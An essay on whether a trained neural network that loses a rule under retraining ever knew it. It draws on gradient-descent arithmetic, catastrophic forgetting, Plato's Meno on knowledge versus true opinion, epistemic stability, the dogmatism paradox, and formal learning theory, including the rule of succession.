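# Whether learned rules survive retraining, and how seeing that a rule must hold differs

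## How a trained system acquires a rule and can lose it

An inductive learner is a person or system that learns general rules from particular examples. A birdwatcher who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white is one. So is a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, when it can do new sums after training on worked ones. A rule here is any general pattern that the learner's answers follow, whether or not the learner can state it.

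Further examples can undo what earlier examples taught, as when the birdwatcher meets a black swan or an engineer trains the network on something else. A long tradition that begins with Plato holds that a person who sees why a rule must hold is not vulnerable to this. Some therefore conclude that a system open to retraining, meaning any further training on new data, does not know the rules it follows. Judging that conclusion requires knowing roughly how a network learns, what makes a rule necessary, and how a rule can be lost.

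### Learning by small corrections

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and the weights determine how the network answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The network acquires its rules through these adjustments, without anyone writing them in by hand.

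The algorithm needs a number that measures how bad a mistake is, called the loss. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the usual loss as the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that really came next. If "jumps" comes after "The quick brown fox", the loss is small if the model gave "jumps" a high probability and large if it gave it a low one.

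The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves each weight the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a procedure for networks with hidden layers that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the actual output and the desired one. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this process as a point moving downhill across a landscape whose height is the loss.

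The arithmetic of training is easy to follow in a network with a single weight, w, that classifies the sum of two odd numbers as even or odd. The network assigns "even" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is one half when w is 0 and approaches 1 as w grows. For a training example labeled "even", the loss is −log p and its gradient is p − 1. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 1, the first step raises w to 0.5 and p to 0.62. After about 55 more steps, w is about 4, p is 0.98, and the network's answers follow the rule.

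If the same network is then trained repeatedly on the sum 3 + 5 with the false label "odd", the loss becomes −log(1 − p), its gradient is p, and w falls from 4 to 3.02, then to 2.06, 1.18, 0.41 and −0.19. Five steps have undone what took more than fifty to learn. Because the gradient is p, the higher the probability the network gave to "even", the more the first false label lowered w. The numbers would be the same if the task were the colour of swans, with "white" in place of "even", because the formula has no term for how good the reasons for a rule are or whether the rule could have been false.

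The update rule has no term for earlier data either. Earlier training affects each step only through the old weights, where the step starts. Practical methods retain slightly more of the past. A 2018 blog post on *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* quotes the 1986 paper's description of a faster variant, which adds to each weight change a fraction α of the previous change. But the effect of older gradients fades quickly. With α at 0.9, a gradient from a hundred steps back contributes less than 0.003% of its original size.

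Training on new data can make a network lose a rule even when the data don't contradict it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with only the last three digits of the sum kept. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Reversing digits doesn't contradict addition, but the tasks share weights, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that steps that fit the new data typically also move the network in directions that matter for the old data. Researchers call such a sharp loss catastrophic forgetting.

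Marek and colleagues eliminated the forgetting by having a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks and training on those alongside each new task. They also found, however, that a model with little spare capacity cannot learn new material without losing some of the old. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) surveys other remedies, including a penalty that keeps the weights near their earlier values. An engineer has to choose to add these remedies, and they preserve whatever the network did before, whether the rules it learned were true or false.

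### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run it through billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad information about language and the world.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to improve the model in a specialist field. In its most common supervised form, the task is still to predict the next token, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* calls it "no different from pre-training". Only the data and the starting weights differ, so a rule learned in pretraining has no special protection during fine-tuning.

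### Rules that have held and rules that must hold

"All swans are white" and "the sum of two odd numbers is even" both cover cases that nobody has examined, and a learner could pick up either from examples alone.

The birdwatcher can rely only on induction, the step from examined cases to unexamined ones. Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, argued that someone who had seen a great many white swans might soundly infer that all swans were probably white. Black swans do not show that the inference was bad, because a probability is relative to the data behind it. But the inference could not have made the conclusion certain, however many white swans the person had seen.

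Deduction starts from premises and reaches a conclusion that cannot be false if the premises are true. The rule about odd numbers has a deductive proof two lines long:

An odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so any two odd numbers are 2m + 1 and 2n + 1. Their sum is 2m + 2n + 2 = 2(m + n + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

Since m and n can be any whole numbers, the proof covers every pair of odd numbers. Euclid proved a more general result in the *Elements*, that any even number of odd numbers has an even sum, by taking one unit away from each. He assumed without proof that an odd number minus one is even, as the commentary in Clark University's *Proposition 22* points out. The definition of "odd" in the first line above closes this gap. The episode is a reminder that people can mistake an incomplete proof for a complete one.

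On most accounts of arithmetic, the rule about odd numbers is necessary, meaning that it could not have been otherwise. Swans, by contrast, could all have been white, though some are not. Kant held in *Critique of Pure Reason* that experience teaches us "what is, but not that it must necessarily be so". If he is right, a thousand correct sums cannot show that the rule must hold, just as a thousand white swans cannot show that all swans must be white.

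Necessity is a property of the rule, and a learner can follow a necessary rule without knowing that it is necessary. A pupil who has checked a rule on a thousand sums and a pupil who has followed its two-line proof will give the same answers, but only the second has grasped its necessity, which means seeing from the reasons for the rule that it must hold. Russell described how this happens in the chapter *On Our Knowledge of General Principles*. We meet the principle in a particular case, then realise that the particulars are irrelevant, and after that further cases add nothing to our certainty. In a 1955 lecture on John Stuart Mill, who had traced arithmetic to experience, Russell recalled that even at eighteen a fresh instance of two and two making four did not strengthen his belief. "All swans are white" felt different to him, as a claim that experience "might, and in fact did, confute".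 This is testimony about how certainty feels, and people have felt just as certain of things that turned out false, but the logical difference between the two kinds of claim does not depend on the feeling.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that adding true premises to a sound induction may make it unsound, which cannot happen to a deductive proof. One black swan refutes a conclusion drawn from a thousand white ones, but no added truth can stop the conclusion of the two-line proof about odd numbers from following. A pupil who relies on that proof and is shown a page of sums that come out odd therefore has no reason to reopen the question and should look for the mistake in the sums. Five false labels were enough to make the tiny network lose the rule because it had no proof to set against them.

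### Three ways to lose a rule

Revision for a reason means giving up a rule because one judges that the evidence counts against it, as the birdwatcher does on seeing a black swan. Such a revision can be reasonable and still abandon a truth. A pupil who learned the rule about odd numbers only from examples may sensibly start to doubt it if a trusted teacher hands out a page of false sums. This counts as a judgment because it depends on the quality of the evidence. The pupil would react differently to the same page from a known prankster, whereas the five false labels would have had the same effect on the one-weight network wherever they came from.

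Later changes to a system's weights can overwrite a rule, and the system would then have to learn it again. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that a model adjusting to new data can overwrite the weights it needed for earlier tasks. This can happen without any evidence against the rule.

A masked rule remains in the system but no longer shows in the system's answers, and a small change brings it back. Some researchers write of "pseudo forgetting" in language models. The phrase comes from the title of a paper that *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites.

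In the tiny network, masking a rule and overwriting it can lead to the same answer. Suppose the network has a second weight, b, which counts towards every answer, while w counts only when both numbers are odd. The probability of "even" for two odd numbers then depends on w + b. The network starts with w = 4 and b = 0 and is trained on sums such as 4 + 3, all correctly labelled "odd". Each step lowers b but leaves w unchanged, because w plays no part in these sums. When b reaches −4.19, the total for 3 + 5 is −0.19, and the network gives "even" a probability of 0.45. The five false labels left the one-weight version at the same total and probability. Here every label was true, and because w is still 4, resetting b to 0 restores the right answer at once.

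The same difficulty arises with people. A pupil who says that 3 + 5 is odd may have been persuaded by some evidence, may have forgotten how parity works, or may be saying what the teacher wants to hear. The answer alone does not show which explanation is right. A teacher can learn more by asking for reasons, rewording the question, or measuring how much practice the pupil needs to recover the rule compared with a beginner. Researchers studying a network can also use a probe, a simple classifier that detects from the network's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

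### The argument and how to test it

The argument against retrainable systems is that a learner who saw that the rule about odd numbers must hold would not drop it because of further examples. Retraining can make a network drop the rule. On this view, the network had not seen that the rule must hold, and a learner who has not seen this does not know the rule.

Two of these steps look vulnerable. The first uses "drop", which might mean any of the three kinds of loss, but only revision for a reason reveals much about how the learner held the rule. For example, a mathematician who loses the proof to a stroke did understand it beforehand. The final step, which infers that a learner who doesn't grasp the rule doesn't know it, is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) observes that most people have never tried to justify their belief that five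 plus five equals ten and probably couldn't, yet for most of them the belief qualifies as knowledge.

Testing the argument on an actual learner, human or artificial, takes four questions:

1. What was learned? The learner may have had the rule from examples alone, or together with the reasons for it.
2. What new data came? They may have been true or false, and they may have contradicted the rule or concerned something else entirely.
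3. What did the learner do? Changing the answer is one possibility. Rejecting the data or hunting for an error in them are others.
4. What was left of the old rule? This is where overwriting and masking come apart.

For the small model that Marek and colleagues trained, the first three questions have clear answers. The model learned addition from examples, was then trained on correct examples of other tasks, and then failed at addition. The fourth question is harder, because accuracy would have collapsed in the same way whether the model had lost the ability to add or had only stopped using it.

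## Plato on why true opinion is lost and knowledge stays

The idea that understanding holds a belief in place goes back to Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates has been asking Meno, a young aristocrat, what virtue is. Meno objects that nobody can search for something he doesn't already know. Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. To show what he means, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and sets him a problem.

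### Doubling the square

Socrates draws a square with 2-foot sides in the sand. The boy works out that its area is 4 square feet and that a square twice as large would have an area of 8. Socrates asks how long the sides of the larger square would be, and the boy answers that they would clearly be twice as long.

But sides of 4 feet give an area of 16 square feet. Socrates extends the drawing until the boy can see four copies of the original square inside the new one. The right length must be between 2 and 4 feet. The boy tries 3 feet, which gives 9 square feet, and admits that he doesn't know the answer.

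Socrates counts this as progress. Earlier the boy would have told any audience, as often as they liked, that a square with double the area needs sides of double the length. Now he knows that he doesn't know, and he has a reason to look further. Socrates never told him that his rule was wrong. The boy dropped it because he counted four squares where he had expected two.

Trying more numbers would not have solved the problem. A side of 2.8 gives an area of 7.84, a side of 2.83 gives 8.0089, and a side of 2.828 gives about 7.998. No fraction gives exactly 8, because the side has to be the square root of 8, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. Socrates allows for this when he tells the boy he may point to the line instead of calculating its length.

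The solution uses the large figure already in the sand, made up of four of the original squares. Across each small square Socrates draws the diagonal that cuts off its outer corner. The four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle, and in Plato's text the boy agrees to these steps:

1. Each diagonal cuts its small square in half.
2. The tilted square contains four of these halves.
3. The original square contains two of them.
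4. Four is twice two, so the tilted square has twice the area of the original, which is 8 square feet.

The side of the double square is therefore the diagonal of the original one.

These steps don't depend on the original side being 2 feet long. If the side is s, each half has an area of s²/2 and the four halves together make 2s². So one drawing covers every square, just as the letters m and n in the proof about odd numbers covered every pair.

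The boy agrees that the tilted figure has four equal sides, but Socrates doesn't ask him about its corners. This leaves a small gap in the lesson, because a rhombus also has four equal sides and need not be a square. The gap is easy to close, since each corner of the tilted figure consists of two half right angles and is therefore a right angle.

Socrates says the boy's opinions have only just stirred in him, "like a dream", and that he will understand them as exactly as anyone if people keep asking him the same questions in different forms. He does not say that the boy already knows the answer. Wolfsdorf explains in *Plato's Epistemology* that the boy has a true belief but doesn't yet adequately grasp why it is true.

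It is hard to tell how much the boy has seen. When Socrates first asks him how large the tilted square is, he says that he doesn't understand, and most of his later replies are "Yes" or a small number. Wolfsdorf answers the complaint that Socrates is simply leading the boy by saying that Socrates lets him follow two wrong paths to make sure that he thinks for himself. This is a fair defence of the first half of the lesson, but a weaker one of the second half, where Socrates supplies the diagonal. The varied questions that Socrates recommends would be a better test, because someone who had only learned when to say "yes" would soon make mistakes.

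### The road to Larissa

Later in Plato's dialogue, Socrates asks what makes knowledge better than true opinion. He compares a man who knows the way to the city of Larissa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Both will lead travellers there equally well. Meno suggests that the man with knowledge will always succeed, while the other will succeed only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second man will also succeed as long as his opinion is right. Meno then wonders why anyone should value knowledge more.

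Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues would run away unless their owners tied them up. He says true opinions are also fine things while they stay, but they "run away out of the human soul" until someone ties them down with what Lamb translates as "causal reasoning". Tying them down turns them into knowledge and makes them last.

"Causal" is a little misleading because, as Wolfsdorf points out, a cause is only one kind of *aitia*, the Greek word being translated. The word covers any explanation of why something is so, including why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Tying an opinion down therefore means explaining why it is true, which is different from having good grounds for believing it. If a truthful oracle declares that Socrates is the wisest of the Greeks, Socrates has excellent grounds for believing it but no idea why it is so. On this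 account, the boy will know the rule about the diagonal when he can see for himself how the halves make it true.

The road to Larissa fits this account badly, because a person learns a road by walking it, and no proof shows that it must lead where it does. Socrates also does not mention necessity here. He asks for an explanation, and many explanations concern things that could have been otherwise. The link with necessity comes from other dialogues. Wedgwood, in *Plato's Theory of Knowledge*, argues that Plato probably believed that all truths that can be genuinely known are necessary, and that people know them by reasoning and not through the senses. Aristotle adopted the view that only necessary truths can be known. On that view, the man who "knows" the road would know it only in a loose, everyday sense.

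Socrates says that his explanation is only conjecture, although he would claim to know that right opinion and knowledge are different.

### From Plato to retraining

When someone applies this passage to a system that can be retrained, the result is an argument in four steps:

1. Knowledge stays, because a reason ties it down.
2. If a system has fitted a rule to examples, only the examples tie the rule down.
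3. Training on contrary examples therefore removes the rule.
4. So the system did not know the rule.

The premise that knowledge stays is Plato's. The two claims about examples are modern, although Plato comes close to the second in *Timaeus*. The speaker there says that persuasion produces true opinion and can also overcome it. Rational insight, which he calls "mind", comes from instruction, always comes with a true reason, and cannot be overcome by persuasion. To get from this to the modern argument, one has to treat training as a kind of persuasion.

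Some modern authors deny outright that machines learn or know anything. The argument from retraining is more interesting because it appeals to something an engineer can observe. But anyone who already accepts that only examples tie the rule down doesn't need that observation to conclude, from Plato's account, that the system doesn't know the rule. Retraining matters to someone who is still unsure. That person sees the rule disappear and infers that no reason was tying it down. The inference works only if a reason would have kept the rule in place through retraining.

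A learner can start from examples and end up with a reason, so learning a rule from examples does not show that only examples tie it down now. The boy worked from one square in the sand, but what he could learn from it applies to every square.

Being able to state a reason doesn't guarantee knowledge either, since a pupil might recite the four steps about the diagonal without understanding any of them. Plato saw this problem in a later dialogue, the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates imagines a child who can list the letters of a name in the right order without understanding why it has that spelling. Wolfsdorf describes a wider difficulty with defining knowledge as true belief plus an account of why it is true, which is that the learner must have some grasp of the account. If he merely believes it, it is unclear how adding one belief to another produces knowledge, but if he has to know it, the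 definition is circular. The *Theaetetus* ends without a solution.

The word "know" also has more than one sense. Wolfsdorf suggests the name "explanatory knowledge" for what Socrates describes, to distinguish it from the ordinary knowledge that people get from a reliable teacher. Wedgwood argues that Plato himself used the Greek words for knowing more strictly in some places than in others. In the strictest sense, a person would have to grasp the whole system of necessary truths, which no human being has done yet. Showing that a neural network lacks knowledge in that sense would not distinguish it from people. The argument needs a sense strict enough to exclude the network but loose enough to include a pupil who understands a short proof. Explanatory knowledge is the best candidate, so the argument should conclude only that the system did not understand why the rule holds.

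### Losing something one understood

In Plato's *Republic*, in Paul Shorey's 1930 translation, Socrates says that people give up a false belief willingly, when they learn better, but lose a true one against their will. He calls it theft when they are argued out of the belief or forget it over time, force when pain changes their minds, and a spell when pleasure or fear does. Socrates wants rulers who will keep believing that they must do what is best for the city, so he proposes exposing candidates to all of these from childhood, as trainers lead colts into noise to see whether they take fright.

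The list is about belief, but in Plato's *Symposium* (1925) the priestess Diotima tells Socrates that we lose knowledge too. She says that we keep knowledge by going over it, which replaces what we are forgetting with a new copy so similar that it seems the same. The small language model in the previous section kept its ability to add in a similar way, by training on examples of addition alongside each new task.

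If Diotima is right, knowledge does not stay by itself. Plato may not have meant every word he gave her, but ordinary cases make the same point. A stroke can make a geometer forget her proof of the rule about the diagonal. Captors could punish her for every correct answer until she sincerely believes that a square with sides of 3 feet has an area of 8. She loses the theorem in both cases, but it does not follow that she never understood it. Her reasons were as good as reasons can be, and the stroke and the captors removed her knowledge without refuting those reasons.

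This is a serious problem for the argument from retraining. If injury or indoctrination can remove a theorem from someone who understood it, then losing a rule through a cause that gives no reason to reject it does not show whether the learner knew it before. Retraining looks very much like such a cause, because the update rule does not depend on reasons.

A critic of such systems can therefore count the loss of a rule against a network only if she credits the network with weighing the contrary examples and giving in to them. If she says instead that training is blind adjustment and involves no weighing of evidence, she can infer as little about the network's earlier state from the loss as she can about the geometer's from the stroke.

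She might reply that blind adjustment also gave the network its rule, so the network never had a reason for it. That argument is about the rule's origin and doesn't depend on retraining. It also isn't decisive, because natural selection is a blind process too, and it produced the brains that follow proofs.

Something could always remove the belief, so a better reply is to ask whether contrary evidence, weighed as evidence, could dislodge it. If the geometer had seen, before her stroke, a page of measurements that put the square on the diagonal at 9 square feet instead of 8, she would have concluded that someone had measured badly. That response shows something about her understanding that the stroke does not. Such a test has to take place while the learner still has the rule. For a language model, a comparable test would present the contrary material in the input and leave the weights unchanged,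 so that any change in the answer came from how the model processed the material.

### Staying put in the face of evidence

This reply also makes better sense of the *Meno*. On a familiar reading, Meno asks why knowing something at a given moment is better than believing it truly at that moment, and Socrates answers that knowledge lasts longer. That is a poor answer to the question, because the two guides are equally useful to today's travellers whatever happens to their beliefs next year. Edward Craig made a related point in 1990 when he noted that someone who needs to know the time in order to act now may not care whether the belief survives until tomorrow. The mismatch suggests that Meno was asking a harder question, and that the stability Socrates had in mind is something other than persistence over time.

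The philosopher Bernard Williams, as Wedgwood reports, thought Plato's point was that knowledge "cannot rationally be rendered doubtful". On his view, Plato was not making the doubtful psychological claim that people forget mere beliefs more readily than what they know. On this reading, strokes, captors and Diotima's remark about forgetting are all irrelevant, because none of them gives anyone a reason to doubt.

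Even so, the claim that knowledge stays may be too strong. Suppose a woman has walked to Larissa many times. Three honest shepherds tell her that a flood has destroyed the bridge and that the road now leads somewhere else. They are wrong, but she has no way of telling, and she sensibly stops believing that the road goes to Larissa. It seems natural to say that she knew the way before she met them and then lost that knowledge. If so, a person can lose knowledge even when she weighs the evidence well. Formal accounts of stable belief face similar cases, because a belief can be stable under some new information but not other information.

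Wedgwood thinks Plato would have denied that she ever knew. On his reading, a belief that is lost under rational pressure was never knowledge. How demanding this is depends on how much pressure knowledge has to withstand. On the strictest version, no possible evidence could rationally undermine a belief that counts as knowledge. That would explain why Plato limits knowledge to what reasoning alone can establish, since some conceivable experience could cast doubt on any belief about roads or swans. On the weakest version, it is enough that no such evidence turns up. A middle version requires that the belief could not easily have been undermined. Das defends a condition of this kind in *Epistemic stability* (2016), arguing that a belief that amounts to knowledge could not easily have been lost to misleading evidence.

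An example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman supports the middle version. A woman reads an accurate newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's associates, who fear a coup, have put out false denials on television. Everyone around her has heard the denials, but by luck she has missed them. Harman thought she does not know about the assassination, although her belief is true and she has good grounds for it. Wedgwood regards this as the closest modern parallel to the beliefs that Plato says run away.

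The middle version has a strange consequence for retrainable systems, if retraining counts as evidence. Imagine two identical copies of a network that adds correctly. One belongs to an engineer who is about to train it on false sums, and the other to an engineer who will never train it again. Only the first could easily lose its rule, so the second might know how to add while the first does not, even though their weights are the same. Someone who accepts Harman's verdict may accept this too, since the newspaper reader's knowledge also depends on what is happening around her. But the argument from retraining was supposed to be about the system itself, and here the difference lies entirely in the engineers' plans.

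Timothy Williamson made the more modest claim in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) that knowledge is less vulnerable to later evidence than mere true belief is, though not invulnerable. One of his examples is a burglar who spends all night searching a house for a diamond. If the burglar knows that there is a diamond in the house, he will probably keep looking. But if he believes it only because someone told him, falsely, that the diamond is under the bed, when it is actually in a drawer, he will give up his true belief as soon as he looks under the bed. A mere true belief can rest on a falsehood that later evidence exposes. It can also survive only by luck among misleading evidence, as the newspaper reader's does. Knowledge has neither weakness, so it is more likely to last.

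Williamson's claim is about likelihood. If a system loses a rule under contrary evidence, it is somewhat less likely that the system knew the rule, but a single loss does not prove that it didn't.

Misleading evidence can still affect someone who has learned a proof. She can doubt whether she followed the proof correctly, and that doubt can be reasonable even when the theorem is necessarily true.

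Suppose a pupil gets each step of a proof right 99.9% of the time, any mistake would make the result false, and she has no other evidence. The odds that her proof is sound are about 499 to 1 if it has two steps and about 19.5 to 1 if it has fifty. If an expert who is wrong once in fifty times then tells her the result is false, she should divide those odds by 49. Her confidence should fall from 99.8% to 91% for the two-step proof, and from 95% to 28% for the fifty-step proof. She should therefore doubt the theorem with the longer proof, even though she may have proved it correctly.

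She can protect herself by checking the result another way. If a second fifty-step route, with its own independent chances of error, leads to the same result, her odds rise to about 380 to 1, and she should still be 89% confident after the expert's denial. This may be part of the value of asking Meno's slave the same questions in many different forms, since each new route to the answer gives him another chance to catch a mistake and another reason to trust what he has seen. Understanding why a rule must hold makes a learner harder to mislead, especially when the reasoning is short and the learner has checked it well.

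It is also not always good for a belief to be hard to change. Saul Kripke devised a puzzle about this, now called the dogmatism paradox, which Harman published in 1973. Suppose the woman knows that her road leads to Larissa. Then it does lead there, so any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, and she can work this out for herself. Since she should not be swayed by misleading evidence, she may as well decide now to ignore anything anyone tells her about the road. Each step seems harmless, but the conclusion would allow people to stop listening as soon as they knew something.

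Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge, even if the evidence is misleading. Once the shepherds have spoken, the woman no longer knows where the road goes, so she is no longer entitled to dismiss what they say as misleading. The Oxford dissertation *Defeasible Knowledge* explores the consequences of this idea. Anyone who accepts Harman's answer has to give up the premise that knowledge always stays, even if the premise covers only threats from evidence. Williamson's version survives because he limited it to people whose minds are in good order. He recognised that a dogmatic belief may outlast knowledge because no evidence affects it.

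A pupil who knows the two-line proof about odd numbers may look as stubborn as a dogmatist when she rejects a page of false sums. But she can find the mistake in each sum and explain why there had to be one, while a dogmatist can only refuse to look. An engineer could make a network equally immovable by freezing its weights, but that would protect its false rules from new data along with its true ones.

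## What a learner who has seen only black ravens can be sure of

Refusing to look at new evidence is a poor policy for anyone, and formal learning theory has a proof of this for inductive learners. The field studies which methods of drawing conclusions from observations are guaranteed to reach the truth eventually. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the cognitive scientist Mark Gold founded it independently in the 1960s.

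### The bold ornithologist and the sceptic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) begins with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether they are all black. A bold ornithologist concludes that all ravens are black after seeing one black raven, and keeps that conclusion unless she sees a raven of another colour. A sceptical ornithologist concludes only what his observations entail. If he sees a white raven, he concludes that not all ravens are black, but as long as every raven he has seen is black, he gives no answer.

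The bold ornithologist, who says that all ravens are black until she sees a white one, ends up right whether or not one appears. If every raven she meets is black, she is right from the start. If one is white, she is wrong until she sees it and right from then on. The sceptic, who gives no answer until he sees a white raven, also ends up right if one appears, but otherwise he never answers the question.

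The bold ornithologist cannot tell which of these worlds she is in. After ten thousand black ravens, her rule may be true or the next raven may refute it, and her records would be the same in either case. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) traces this worry to Sextus Empiricus in the second century. Sextus argued that anyone who reviews only some of the cases may miss one that contradicts the rule, and that nobody can review them all. William James accepted this, and wrote that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer, but he thought people could still know things without knowing for certain that they knew them.

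A learner who has seen only black ravens has to keep her rule open to withdrawal. If she decided after a thousand black ravens that nothing would change her mind, and the next raven were white, she would be permanently wrong. The same is true of any other number, because the next raven could always be the first white one. A learner who makes the rule irrevocable at any point gives up the guarantee of reaching the truth. So if an inductive learner would drop its rule after seeing contrary examples, that doesn't mean it learned badly.

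### What observations can settle

Learning theorists call a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number of observations will eventually entail it. They call it refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will eventually rule it out. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, since one white raven would establish it but no number of black ones could exclude it. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. (Both verdicts assume that if there is a white raven, the ornithologist will come across it sooner or later.)

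A set of rival hypotheses is identifiable in the limit if some learner will settle permanently on the true one after finitely many observations, whichever one is true. This can happen even when observations can neither verify nor refute any of the rivals. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any finite collection of swans fits both hypotheses, because the birds of the wrong colour might be the exceptions. A learner who waited for a contradiction before giving up "white" could go on explaining away black swans for ever, so a good learner has to abandon a rule that still fits everything it has seen. A learner who switches whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour will end up right, because the exceptions eventually run out.

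By contrast, a tautology such as "The first raven is black or not black" is true whatever anyone observes, so it follows from any evidence, or from none. If arithmetic is necessary, the same is true of the rule that two odd numbers have an even sum, and no observation could count against it. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that learners with limited reasoning ability may not be able to tell straight away whether evidence contradicts a theory. The same limits can keep them from recognising a necessary truth.

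### Counting changes of mind

Reaching the truth eventually is a weak requirement, because it allows a learner to give any number of unreasonable answers first. A learner could insist through a million black ravens that some raven is white, then adopt the bold policy, and still succeed in the limit. *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) describes one remedy, which is to count how many times a learner might have to change its answer and prefer learners whose worst case is lowest. Moving from "no opinion yet" to a definite answer doesn't count as a change.

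This count helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Emeralds are grue(3) if the first two that anyone examines are green and all the rest are blue, and grue(t) is defined in the same way for every other number t. After one green emerald, the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" but also grue(2), grue(3) and so on without end. The puzzle is why we should expect the next emerald to be green.

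Suppose that one of these hypotheses is true. A learner who answers "all green" until a blue emerald appears will change her answer at most once, because the position of the first blue emerald reveals which grue hypothesis is correct. A learner who answers "grue(3)" after one green emerald may have to change her answer twice. Two more green emeralds would refute "grue(3)", and if green emeralds kept coming, she would eventually have to answer "all green", or she would never find the truth if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald could then force a second change. The same argument applies to any other grue hypothesis, so a reliable learner who wants to change her answer at most once must answer "all green" or give no answer for as long as the emeralds are green.

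The result depends on which possibilities are being considered, and Schulte mentions versions of the puzzle in which the same reasoning favours a grue hypothesis. The result also doesn't determine how many emeralds to examine before answering. A learner who waits for a hundred does as well by this standard as one who answers after the first, though she takes longer to reach the truth.

Genin and Kelly, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, call a change of mind regressive if the learner gives up a truth for a falsehood. The bold ornithologist never makes a regressive change, because she drops "all ravens are black" only when a white raven has shown it to be false. If all ravens are black and she observes them correctly, she will hold her true opinion for ever, even if she has no idea why they are black. A true opinion can therefore last without an explanation, provided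 that the learner receives only true data.

### How probable the rule becomes

A more cautious learner might give the rule a probability. Suppose that each raven has the same unknown chance p of being black, independently of the others, and that before seeing any ravens she treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. For her, the probability that the first n ravens are all black is the average of pⁿ over all those values:

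∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the probability that the first n + k are all black is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability that the next k ravens are all black, given that the first n were:

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

For the next raven, k is 1 and the probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous by applying it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

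After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, a learner should be 99.9% sure that the next one will be black. But the probability that the next 1,000 will all be black is 1,001/2,001, or about one half, and for the next million it is about 0.1%. This probability tends to zero as the number of future ravens grows. If the supply of ravens never ends, the learner gives the rule that they are all black a probability of zero, despite being almost certain about the next one.

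Putnam tested probabilistic methods by asking whether a true generalisation would eventually get a probability above one half. This learner fails the test because her prior gives no weight to the single value p = 1, so her probability for the rule stays at zero however many black ravens she sees. If she had instead given "all ravens are black" a probability of 1/10 at the start and spread the other 9/10 evenly, the rule would have a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 10) after n black ravens. After 1,000 black ravens that is 99.1%, compared with zero under her original prior. The probability approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it, and one white raven would reduce it to zero.

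### Certainty that evidence cannot move

She could also start out with a probability of 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would then keep it there. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and the last term vanishes. The top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the result is 1. The only exception is evidence that would be impossible if H were true, such as a white raven seen beyond any doubt. The formula then becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

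Real evidence usually leaves some room for error. Suppose several people independently report white ravens, and each report is 500 times more likely if white ravens exist than if they don't. Someone who began 99.9999% sure that all ravens are black should be about 80% sure after two reports and less than 1% sure after three. But a person who began 100% sure would still be 100% sure after a million reports, and would have to conclude that every report was a mistake.

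This protection doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. The person who began at 1 would explain away every report of a white raven, even on an island full of them. Probability theory requires a probability of 1 for every tautology, but a learner has to work out which claims are tautologies, and if it assigns 1 to a falsehood, Bayes' rule can never lower that probability. A learner can also have a good reason for a belief without giving it a probability of 1. The pupil with a two-step proof in the previous section allowed for a slip in her reasoning, so an expert's denial could still lower her confidence.

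### More data from the same source

A learner can become immovable in a more limited way. Gold studied learners that receive sentences of an unknown language and have to find its grammar. A text for a language is an endless list of its sentences, in any order, that includes each one at least once. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct grammar, whichever text it receives.

*Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference* (Blum and Blum, 1975) showed that every successful learner has what researchers now call a locking sequence. *Normal Forms for (Semantically) Witness-Based Learners in Inductive Inference* (Doskoč and Kötzing, 2020) defines this as a finite run of sentences from the language after which the learner's answer is correct and no further sentences from the same language can change it.

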